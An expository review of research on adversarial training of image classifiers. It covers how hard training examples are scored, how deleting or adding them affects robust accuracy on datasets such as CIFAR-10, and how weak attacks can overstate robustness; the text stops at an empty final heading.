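# Deleting hard training examples and adding more data: effects on adversarial robustness

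## Adversarial training, hard examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Such a network may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that a person could not tell from the original. The most widely used remedy is adversarial training, which includes such altered images in training. It works to a degree, but it requires a lot of computation and data. Since 2021, however, several groups have reported that removing some training images, usually the ones networks most often get wrong, can make the resulting network more robust.

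Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Random guessing scores 10%. Researchers report a network's standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack. A change to the training data can raise one and lower the other.

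### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the term for an image *x* that the classifier correctly assigns to class *c*. An altered image *z* is an adversarial example if the classifier assigns it to a class other than *c*, *z* is still a valid image, and the distance between *x* and *z* is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), though some experiments use straight-line distance over all pixel values (the ℓ2 norm). The common ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which allows each colour value to change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

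Adversarial training in its present form goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations. For a finite training set the problem reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for a training image and its label, $\delta_i$ for the perturbation and ℓ for the loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. The maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause on each image, and training adjusts the weights to minimize these losses.

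Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is also used to attack trained networks. In their CIFAR-10 set-up, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, each training step starts by taking a batch of images and adding random noise of at most 8 to every pixel value. The program then computes whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, moves it by 2 in that direction, and brings any value more than 8 from the original back to that limit. It does this seven times. The limit is needed because seven moves of 2 could carry a value 14 away from its start. The program then changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the perturbed images. It discards those images and, the next time it uses the same photograph, builds a new perturbation against the new weights.

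The seven extra gradient computations account for most of the slowdown; adversarial training typically runs more than ten times slower than ordinary training. A robust classifier can also need a much more complicated boundary than an ordinary one, because it has to separate boxes of half-width ε around the points rather than just the points. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting a single class for every image. The boxes are hardest to separate around images that lie close to another class.

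A widely used variant, TRADES, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into two parts: images that the network misclassifies outright, and images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the boundary. Their loss has a term for each:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\;+\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)$$

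The clean-loss term rewards correct answers on the unaltered image. The penalty grows as the prediction for the perturbed image departs from the prediction for the original, regardless of the label. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. On CIFAR-10, a small network reached 91.31% standard and 26.53% robust accuracy with 1/λ at 0.1, 87.01% and 44.68% at 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at 5. Some loss of standard accuracy is therefore normal whenever robustness rises, with or without deleting training examples.

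### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

A network's true robust accuracy is its accuracy against the best possible attack within the perturbation budget. Any actual attack may miss some adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. For example, one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks scored 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

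More steps do not always repair the problem. Croce and Hein trace many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. If a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks that needs no tuning:

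- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that shortens its own steps when progress stalls;
- Auto-PGD on a loss that does not change when the network's scores are all larger or smaller by a constant factor, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network's outputs.

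When AutoAttack was run on more than 50 published models, it lowered the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark.

The adaptive attack A3 is a faster alternative. It records which starting directions led to successful attacks on a given network and reuses them, and it progressively gives up on images that resist, so that the remaining computation goes to images that may still fall. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, tested it on nearly 50 models and got figures about 0.1 points below AutoAttack's on average, with roughly a tenth of the forward passes through the network. Three of the defences they tested on CIFAR-10 show how much depends on the attack:

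| Defence | Robust accuracy under PGD (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Under A3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 54.02 | 53.08 | 53.01 |
| Feature Scatter | 54.63 | 36.62 | 36.31 |
| Regularization | 52.77 | 1.35 | 0.89 |

Judged by PGD alone, the three are about equally good.

The danger is particularly relevant to work on hard examples, because some of the misleading figures come from methods that treat training images unequally. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) compared ordinary PGD training with GAIRAT, which gives training images different weights. GAIRAT had higher accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack (59.51% against 52.07%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (32.34% against 48.12%). Claims that deletion or reweighting improves robustness therefore need support from tests at least as strong as AutoAttack or A3.

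Even strong attacks give only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences by designing attacks for each one, and concluded that this work cannot be automated. For plain adversarial training and TRADES, the gap between measured and true robust accuracy is probably small, since several quite different attacks give nearly the same figure.

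### Scoring the difficulty of a training image

Deleting hard examples requires ranking the training images by difficulty. The simplest score is an image's average 0-1 loss over the epochs (passes through the training set). The loss is 1 when the network misclassifies the image and 0 when it does not, so the average is the fraction of epochs in which the network misclassifies the image. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compute this score on unperturbed images, because the perturbed versions differ between training algorithms and between epochs.

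Dong and colleagues count successes on the perturbed images instead. Their learning stability is the fraction of epochs in which the network classifies the perturbed image correctly:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{T}\,\Big|\{\,t\le T : f_t(x+\delta)=y\,\}\Big|$$

where $f_t$ is the network at epoch *t* and *T* is the number of epochs. A low value marks a hard image, which they call low-quality. The values themselves shift with the set-up, but the ranking stays much the same across random starts, training methods and network designs.

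EL2N (error L2-norm) also depends on how confident the network is. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define it as the expected length of the error vector, $\mathbb{E}\,\|p(x)-y\|_2$, where $p(x)$ lists the predicted probabilities and *y* is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. In practice they average over ten training runs. The score is 0 for complete confidence in the right class and √2, about 1.41, for complete confidence in a single wrong one. It approximates the size of the gradient that an image contributes, and so how much the image can change the weights. Paul and colleagues devised it for ordinary training, where the custom is to delete the easiest images first, in ascending order of EL2N (*Data Pruning*, 2026), whereas this report concerns deleting the hardest.

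Margin is the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. For a linear classifier with weights *w* and offset *b*, it equals $|w^\top x+b|/\|w\|$ in straight-line distance. If a correctly classified image has a margin larger than ε, measured with the same kind of distance as the attack budget, no attack within the budget can change its classification. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that in a linear model, the images with the smallest margins have the largest losses. Their difficulty score ranks images by average loss on the perturbed version, from 0 for the hardest to 1 for the easiest.

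In a hypothetical example of how the scores work, a network with three classes (car, deer, horse) trains for five epochs on a set that includes a clear photograph of a car and a blurred one of a deer.

| Image | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, unperturbed | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| Car, perturbed | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
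| Deer, unperturbed | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Deer, perturbed | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

The car's average 0-1 loss is 1/5 = 0.2 and the deer's is 3/5 = 0.6. Learning stability is 3/5 = 0.6 for the car and 1/5 = 0.2 for the deer. Suppose that at epoch 3 the network gives the car photograph probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The error vector is (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05), with length √0.015, or about 0.12. For the deer the probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so the error vector is (0.1, −0.5, 0.4), with length about 0.65, even though the network classifies the photograph correctly. If the car's margin at that epoch is 0.05 and the deer's is 0.01, a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can push the deer across the boundary but not the car.

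The deer is the harder image by every score here, but the scores can conflict. If the network always classifies an image correctly when it is unperturbed and always misclassifies it when it is perturbed, the image has a 0-1 loss of 0, the easiest possible, and a learning stability of 0, the hardest possible. So two experiments that both delete "the hardest 10%" may be deleting different images.

Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the easiest CIFAR-10 images in a class look very similar, while the hardest are varied, and some are ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Dong and colleagues inspected their low-quality images by hand and concluded that wrong labels alone do not account for them.

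### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Measured robustness depends as much on when training stops as on which attack is used. By 2020, researchers normally trained large networks for as long as possible, because test accuracy usually kept improving or at least held steady. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that longer adversarial training can instead reduce robust test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on the perturbed training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting.

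Robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks also fell as training continued on every dataset tested. It dropped from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100 (images in 100 classes), and from 37.3% to 14.5% on the much larger ImageNet, where the attack budget was 4/255. The same decline occurred with TRADES, and gentler learning-rate schedules made it smoother but did not prevent it.

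The most effective single remedy was early stopping, which keeps the network from the point in training when it was most robust. Using test images to choose that point would inflate the measured accuracy, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to choose it. With a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint chosen on the test set. Early stopping also removed much of the apparent advantage of newer algorithms. In a like-for-like comparison, plain PGD training stopped at its best point reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% that TRADES had reported.

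Deleting training images might raise the final checkpoint's accuracy only by preventing robust overfitting. Early stopping would give the same gain without deleting anything. A stricter test compares the best checkpoint from training with deletion to the best checkpoint from training without it.

Of the remedies that Rice and colleagues tried, only combining early stopping with 500,000 additional images clearly improved on early stopping alone. This fits the common view, which Lee and colleagues also state, that adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training and gains more from each addition. Deleting certain images has nevertheless increased robustness, although this view implies that deleting any image should lower it or at best leave it unchanged.

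## Experiments that delete hard examples from standard datasets

In 2021, Dong and colleagues tested that implication. They ranked the training images by learning stability, deleted a growing share of them starting with the hardest, and trained a network from scratch on the rest each time. For comparison, they did the same after deleting equal numbers of images at random. They kept everything else the same, including the network (ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design), the 160 epochs of training and the budget of 8/255. For each run they report the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack reached during training, so any gain from deletion is in addition to the gain from early stopping.

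Deleting images at random lowered robust accuracy quickly. When the hardest images were deleted first, PGD training lost less than one percentage point of robust accuracy with up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) removed. Deleting only the very hardest images gave higher robust accuracy than training on the full set, for both PGD and TRADES on CIFAR-10 and for TRADES on the other two datasets. Dong and colleagues report no such rise for PGD training on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

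The table gives the results of deleting the hardest 20% of CIFAR-10. The gains are small and come with a drawback. In two of the four comparisons, the network trained with a perturbation budget of 12/255, but the attack at test time used 8/255.

| Training method | Training budget | Standard accuracy, all images (%) | Standard accuracy, 20% deleted (%) | Robust accuracy, all images (%) | Robust accuracy, 20% deleted (%) |
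|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 83.92 | 82.26 | 48.12 | 48.24 |
| PGD | 12/255 | 76.08 | 77.85 | 48.95 | 49.22 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 81.73 | 78.16 | 48.18 | 49.35 |
| TRADES | 12/255 | 76.56 | 73.53 | 45.40 | 46.85 |

At the usual perturbation budget, deleting hard examples raised PGD training's robust accuracy by 0.12 points and lowered its standard accuracy by 1.66 points. TRADES gained 1.17 points of robust accuracy and lost 3.57 points of standard accuracy. But Dong and colleagues fixed the TRADES weight 1/λ at 6, and a higher weight might have given the same robustness with a smaller loss of standard accuracy, without deleting any images.

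Dong and colleagues do not recommend deleting hard images as a defence, because those images help standard accuracy. When they split CIFAR-10 into a harder and an easier half and trained on each without perturbations, the harder half gave higher standard accuracy.

Deleting hard images had a much clearer effect on robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the late decline in robust accuracy disappeared once about 30% of the images were deleted for PGD, or about 50% for TRADES. Random deletion didn't remove the decline at any training set size, so a smaller training set does not prevent it by itself. Liu and colleagues saw the same contrast in networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy held steady to the end of training when those were the easiest images, but fell when they were chosen at random.

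The result also depends on the attack. Dong and colleagues repeated the 20% deletion on CIFAR-10 five times. The network trained on all the images scored about two points higher under PGD with 10 or 1,000 steps than the one trained without the hardest, which on its own would suggest that deletion harms robustness. But the average difference was smaller than the variation between runs under Square Attack and RayS, two attacks that need no gradients, and the order could reverse under AutoAttack.

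Deleting hard examples seems to help larger networks less. Dong and colleagues varied the depth of a Wide ResNet, a family of networks with broader layers, and deleted the hardest 20% of examples each time. The gain was largest for the shallowest networks, shrank as depth increased, and became a loss for the 34-layer version. Larger training budgets increased the gain.

### Deleting hard images late in training

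Lee and colleagues deleted hard images late in training. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on all of CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, scoring the images during training, then deleted some and trained on the rest for another 20 epochs. They first cut the learning rate at epoch 100, so the deletion came shortly before the point when robust overfitting usually starts. They compared the best checkpoints under the A3 attack.

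Deleting the hardest 10,000 of the 50,000 images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% and lowered standard accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Deleting the easiest 10,000 instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%, while standard accuracy barely changed, at 87.27%. Robust accuracy differed by 3.65 points between the two reduced training sets, although both had 40,000 images.

They then varied the share of deleted images from 0 to 35%. Robust accuracy rose until they had deleted roughly the hardest 20%, then declined. The best share to delete depended on the perturbation budget, and Lee and colleagues consider finding it for a given dataset and budget intractable.

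A smaller experiment used training sets in which hard images were far more common than normal. A ResNet-18 was trained for 100 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, half chosen as the hardest and half at random. Training then continued either with all the images or without the hard half. Dropping the hard half improved test accuracy in both ordinary and adversarial training, but more in adversarial training. With 20,000 images split the same way, robust accuracy rose after the learning-rate cut if the hard images were dropped, but fell if they were kept.

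The broadest comparison covers four datasets, two training methods and three budgets, always with the hardest 10% deleted. One of the datasets, STL-10, has larger photographs and only 5,000 labelled training images. In each cell, the first figure is for the full training set and the second is for the set after deletion.

| Dataset | Training method | ε | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under PGD (%) | Robust accuracy under A3 (%) | Change under A3 |
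|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 8/255 | 87.19 → 86.44 | 56.44 → 56.18 | 51.80 → 52.56 | +0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 8/255 | 85.66 → 84.07 | 58.46 → 58.04 | 54.08 → 54.64 | +0.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 8/255 | 62.88 → 62.28 | 31.82 → 31.64 | 27.36 → 28.05 | +0.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 8/255 | 60.78 → 60.61 | 33.19 → 33.53 | 28.05 → 29.01 | +0.96 |
| SVHN | PGD | 8/255 | 92.96 → 92.68 | 52.88 → 55.52 | 35.20 → 40.87 | +5.67 |
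| SVHN | TRADES | 8/255 | 91.84 → 91.54 | 59.14 → 60.27 | 47.46 → 47.79 | +0.33 |
| STL-10 | PGD | 8/255 | 66.95 → 66.75 | 36.49 → 35.27 | 33.12 → 33.15 | +0.03 |
| STL-10 | TRADES | 8/255 | 66.40 → 65.39 | 36.27 → 37.39 | 33.16 → 34.91 | +1.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 4/255 | 91.78 → 91.24 | 72.60 → 73.03 | 71.96 → 72.64 | +0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 4/255 | 90.36 → 89.12 | 74.37 → 73.76 | 73.50 → 73.32 | −0.18 |
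| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 2/255 | 94.17 → 92.95 | 83.20 → 82.73 | 83.04 → 82.70 | −0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 2/255 | 93.32 → 92.08 | 84.42 → 83.84 | 84.29 → 83.69 | −0.60 |

Standard accuracy fell in all twelve comparisons. Robust accuracy under A3 rose in all eight at 8/255, usually by less than one point.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, deleting hard examples improved robustness only under the stronger attack, A3. PGD-trained networks lost 0.26 points under PGD and gained 0.76 under A3, and TRADES-trained networks also lost under PGD and gained under A3. Dong and colleagues had found the same pattern with AutoAttack. In both studies, PGD overestimates the robustness of the network trained on all images, and deletion reduces the overestimate. Dong and colleagues suspect that hard images from different classes, which lie close together near the boundary, distort the loss in a way that makes PGD less effective.

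The largest gain from deletion, 5.67 points on SVHN with PGD training, comes from an unusually weak baseline. The baseline's robust accuracy fell from 52.88% under PGD to 35.20% under A3, a drop of almost 18 points, compared with fewer than 5 on CIFAR-10. TRADES reached 47.46% on SVHN without deletion, well above the PGD-trained network even after its gain, and deletion added only 0.33 points to the TRADES result. The gain with PGD training therefore probably reflects a training run that went badly, and is weak evidence of how much deletion can add to a good one.

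The effect of deletion depends on the perturbation budget, as Dong and colleagues' results would suggest. Deletion helped both training methods at 8/255, helped only PGD training at 4/255 and hurt both at 2/255. Fewer images are unlearnable at a small budget, so the deleted 10% presumably includes more images that the network can still use.

Part of the benefit of deleting hard images may come from changing the mix of classes. Lee and colleagues delete the hardest images regardless of class, and these fall mostly in the animal classes, such as cats and deer. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, while deleting 500 images from every class raised it to only 54.22%. They repeated the comparison with three other difficulty scores: EL2N, average cross-entropy loss, and the C-score, which estimates how often networks trained without an image would classify it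 correctly. Deletion regardless of class gave between 54.25% and 54.45%, and balanced deletion gave between 53.97% and 54.07%, no better than deleting nothing. Removing many images of hard classes may make a network favour the other classes, which are easier to defend. Lee and colleagues do not break the deletion results down by class, so this explanation is untested.

They also deleted the hardest 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from the first epoch and measured accuracy at the end of training. Robust accuracy under A3 rose from 46.07% to 48.81% with PGD training and from 46.69% to 48.78% with TRADES. These gains are several times larger than those at the best checkpoints, because the full-data networks had overfitted by the end of training. In the main experiment, the best checkpoints of full-data networks reached 51.80% and 54.08%. If the two sets of runs are comparable, deleting the hard images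 and training to the end produces a less robust network than keeping them and stopping early.

### Whether adding the hard images back helps

Liu and colleagues instead started with the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and added harder ones in steps of 10,000 until they had the full 50,000, training a ResNet-18 with PGD on each set. More data made the network more robust when they chose the checkpoint on a validation set, but not always when they used the last epoch. They found the same on SVHN, using the easiest 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 images and then the whole set. They concluded that hard images can still benefit adversarial training if the method uses them differently from easy ones.

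This agrees with Dong and colleagues' results over most of the range, although they also stopped training early and still found that the hardest images were useless or harmful. Both studies show that a network trained on the easiest 10,000 or 20,000 images is less robust than one trained on 40,000. They can disagree only about the last steps. The final step, from 40,000 to 50,000 images, adds back the 20% that Dong and colleagues deleted. For PGD training, the only method Liu and colleagues used here, Dong and colleagues measured a difference of 0.12 points at that step, which is too small to contradict Liu and colleagues' result.

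The choice of attack probably accounts for the rest. Liu and colleagues plot robust error at every epoch, and since AutoAttack is too slow to run that often, their curves most likely come from PGD. Under PGD, Dong and colleagues also found that the full set did about two points better than the reduced one. Liu and colleagues also kept the classes balanced, which removed most of the benefit of deletion in Lee and colleagues' experiment. How difficulty was scored is a less likely cause, because Liu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.95 between rankings by average loss and rankings by average 0-1 error.

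The studies are compatible if the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10 adds almost nothing to a PGD-trained network's true robustness but adds a point or two to its score against PGD. Running AutoAttack on Liu and colleagues' selected checkpoints would test this. Liu and colleagues' SVHN result is not evidence for or against Lee and colleagues' gain on that dataset, because going from 40,000 images to the full 73,257 restores 45% of the dataset, and the perturbation budget is smaller, at about 5/255.

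### Deleting images to save computation

Adversarial training time is proportional to the number of images, so some researchers delete images for speed and accept a loss of accuracy. In *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used a fast form of adversarial training that takes a single attack step per image. They deleted part of the data once, early in training, did not use early stopping, and tested with AutoAttack. Their main loss-based method removes equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss images. The CIFAR-10 results are averages over 30 runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

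| Deleted | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.68 ± 0.27 | 44.59 ± 0.27 | 30.2 |
| 20%, at random | 73.26 ± 0.85 | 39.63 ± 0.62 | 25.6 |
| 20%, by loss | 70.71 ± 1.42 | 37.84 ± 1.11 | 26.4 |
| 60%, at random | 64.04 ± 1.48 | 33.54 ± 1.30 | 16.0 |
| 60%, by loss | 50.64 ± 2.09 | 25.32 ± 1.43 | 16.6 |

Every deletion reduced robustness, and choosing images by loss was worse than choosing them at random. When further experiments tested the two ends of the loss ranking separately, deleting the lowest-loss images caused most of the harm. Deleting only the highest-loss images was slightly worse than random deletion and mainly reduced standard accuracy.

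Kaufmann and colleagues nevertheless report that dropping more data makes networks more robust when performance is not limited by a lack of data. Their main numerical support comes from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where loss-based deletion of 60% of the images raised average robust accuracy from 70.05% to 70.11%. The standard deviations across the 30 runs were 7.29 and 7.81 points, so the difference between the two averages is uncertain by about 2 points, more than thirty times the gain. Deleting only 20% of the images this way gave 67.43%. The results show that many MNIST images are redundant, but are not evidence that deletion improves robustness.

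The CIFAR-10 result for high-loss images is harder to reconcile with Dong and colleagues, who found that deleting the hardest images first worked far better than deleting images at random. One likely reason is that the two studies ranked images differently. Kaufmann and colleagues used each image's loss at one early epoch of single-step training, whereas Dong and colleagues averaged over ten complete runs of PGD training. Liu and colleagues compared different rankings by placing every image on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. An image's position shifted by 0.17 on average between single-step and PGD training, roughly half the shift expected between two unrelated rankings. An image with high loss at an early epoch may also be one that the network has not learned yet.

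Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, chose images for how well they represent the whole set, regardless of difficulty. They tried two rules, and every 20 epochs a program used one of them to select a new subset:

- Adv-GLISTER looks for the subset that gives the network the best predictions on perturbed validation images.
- Adv-GRAD-MATCH looks for a weighted subset whose combined gradient is as close as possible to the gradient of the full training set.

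When TRADES training used 30% of CIFAR-10, an epoch took 121 or 138 seconds, depending on the rule for choosing the subset, compared with 416 seconds for the full set. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.06% to 41.61% or 42.19%, and standard accuracy fell from 82.73% to 77.62% or 75.67%. With half of CIFAR-100, training was almost twice as fast, and robust accuracy fell from 23.39% to 20.57% or 20.42%. Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs instead of 100 helped only slightly. Robust accuracy under PGD rose gradually towards the full-data figure as the subset grew from 10% to 70% of CIFAR-10.

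These results do not support the abstract's claim of "similar or superior" accuracy. One of the few improvements came with MART, a variant of TRADES that gives more weight to images the network classifies with low confidence. Training with MART on the half of CIFAR-100 chosen by Adv-GRAD-MATCH raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 25.08% to 26.11%, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.66% to 21.24%. Testing with PGD alone would have made deletion look successful here, the reverse of what happened with Dong and colleagues' networks.

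Robustness on CIFAR-100 fell by almost three points when Li and colleagues trained on half the images, but by less than one when Dong and colleagues deleted 60%. The training methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that selecting examples by difficulty preserves more robustness. However, this saves no time if the ranking requires full training runs. In *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2022) timed Dong and colleagues' method with half of CIFAR-10 deleted. It took 39,971 seconds, including the training that produces the ranking, compared with 20,200 for ordinary adversarial training on the full set.

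Mendonça and colleagues' own method makes the opposite selection. From each batch, which contains both clean and perturbed images, it keeps the half with the highest loss. It outperformed Dong and colleagues' selection and random selection, especially in standard accuracy. But the comparison favours it, because training partly on clean images tends to improve standard accuracy under any selection rule, and because Mendonça and colleagues tested robustness only with PGD, the attack under which Dong and colleagues' own networks looked worse than they were. The experiment does confirm that deleting half of CIFAR-10 substantially lowers standard accuracy.

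None of these methods has been shown to work on very large training sets. *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (2024) reports that the few existing techniques for selecting data in adversarial training do not scale to such sets, even though training requires more computation as researchers add synthetic images.

### Controls, random variation and the source of the scores

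Networks train for a fixed number of epochs, so deleting images reduces both the size of the training set and the number of weight updates. Dong and colleagues used random deletion of the same number of images as a control for hardest-first deletion, which rules out both reductions as explanations for the difference. Lee and colleagues compared hardest-first deletion mainly with deletion of the easiest images, which exaggerates the contrast if easy images are especially valuable, as Kaufmann and colleagues' results suggest. Both groups also report gains over the full training set, and these do not depend on the control because the full set has more images and more updates.

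Random variation between runs is a more serious problem for gains of about one point. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues' table of gains reports the spread across runs, so it can only be estimated roughly from Kaufmann and colleagues' 30 runs, which used a different training method. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.27 points, as in their full-data CIFAR-10 networks, the difference between two single runs would typically vary by about 0.4 points. If the run on the reduced set instead has a standard deviation of 0.62, as in their random 20% deletion, the difference would vary by about 0.7. Dong and colleagues' gain of 0.12 for PGD training is well inside that range. Lee and colleagues' 0.76 at 10% deletion is borderline, while their 1.56 at 20% and Dong and colleagues' 1.17 for TRADES are probably real.

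The test set also adds uncertainty. With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, a single accuracy figure has a sampling error of about half a percentage point. The difference between two networks' accuracies has a smaller error than it would if the figures were independent, because both networks are tested on the same images.

All eight of Lee and colleagues' comparisons at 8/255 showed gains, and this consistency is better evidence than any single gain. If deletion had no effect, each comparison would be as likely to show a loss as a gain, and all eight would show gains about once in 256 attempts. They also used the same 10% share in all eight. The gain at 20% deserves more caution because it is the peak of a curve, and reporting the best of many shares tends to show a gain even when there is none.

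Results for larger networks conflict. Dong and colleagues found that deleting 20% of the training examples hurts the robustness of a 34-layer Wide ResNet, while Lee and colleagues found that deletion helps a 28-layer one of the same width. The difference could be due to depth, the timing of the deletion, or the perturbation budget used in training, which was 12/255 in Dong and colleagues' experiment. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

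In both studies, the difficulty scores come from networks trained on the images that were later deleted. Producing the reduced training set therefore requires training on the full dataset first, ten times in Dong and colleagues' case, though this does not leak information about the test set. In Lee and colleagues' main experiments, the network itself also trained on the hard images for 90 epochs before they were removed. Those experiments show that it is better to stop training on hard images at a certain point, which is a weaker claim than that it is better never to train on them. Dong and colleagues' retraining from scratch supports the stronger claim, but with smaller gains for PGD training.

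A difficulty ranking can also become outdated as images are deleted. *Data Pruning*, by Freese and Theunissen, examines this using ordinary training without perturbations. They averaged their scores over ten networks, trained three new networks at each level of deletion and included a random control. They could delete about 40% of their CIFAR-10 training set, easiest images first, with almost no loss. When they deleted nearly everything, random deletion produced better networks than either easiest-first or hardest-first deletion. They attribute this to the fact that an image's value depends on which others remain, since an image that duplicates many others in a large set may be the only one of its kind in a small set. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues recalculated difficulty after deleting images. The decline that Lee and colleagues observed beyond 20% may therefore come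 partly from an outdated ranking, and rescoring the remaining images after each deletion might make it possible to delete more.

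## What models do with hard examples during training

Deletion experiments compare finished networks, so they can show that hard images lower robust accuracy but not how. Several groups have therefore followed hard images through training, trained networks on hard images alone, or changed the labels of hard images. Most conclude that an adversarially trained network memorises hard images, meaning that it fits them in a way that does not carry over to new images, and that it becomes less robust elsewhere in the process. The main rival explanation is that many hard images have the wrong label, either from the start or after the attack alters them.

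### When networks fit easy and hard images

Liu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into ten groups by difficulty and recorded each group's average loss while a ResNet-18 trained on the whole set with PGD. Early in training, the loss on the easiest tenth fell much faster than the loss on harder groups. Late in training, the loss on the harder groups fell fastest, and robust test error rose over the same period. When training ran for 600 epochs, three times as long, the model also fitted the easy images first and the hard ones later.

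Lee and colleagues saw the same sequence in a 28-layer Wide ResNet after the learning rate was cut at epoch 100. Robust accuracy on the hardest 10,000 training images began to rise just as robust test accuracy began to fall quickly. Accuracy on the easiest 10,000 did not change, so fitting those images is unlikely to have caused the decline. Both changes were smaller with smaller perturbation budgets, and in ordinary training, test accuracy fell only slightly.

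Hard images may matter so much at this stage because they have more influence on the weights when the attack is stronger. That influence depends on the size of an image's gradient, which the length of its error vector (the EL2N score) approximates. Lee and colleagues measured these lengths after the learning-rate cut in networks trained with budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Easy images had short error vectors at every budget, while those of hard images grew considerably longer as the budget increased.

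The learning-rate cut sets off both the fitting of hard images and the decline, so the curves alone do not prove that one causes the other. Experiments that change the training data are better evidence. The decline disappeared when Dong and colleagues deleted enough hard images, but not when they deleted images at random. Lee and colleagues, in an experiment with 20,000 images, found a similar effect when they dropped the hard half, whereas robust test accuracy fell when they continued training on the hard half alone.

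### Training on hard images alone

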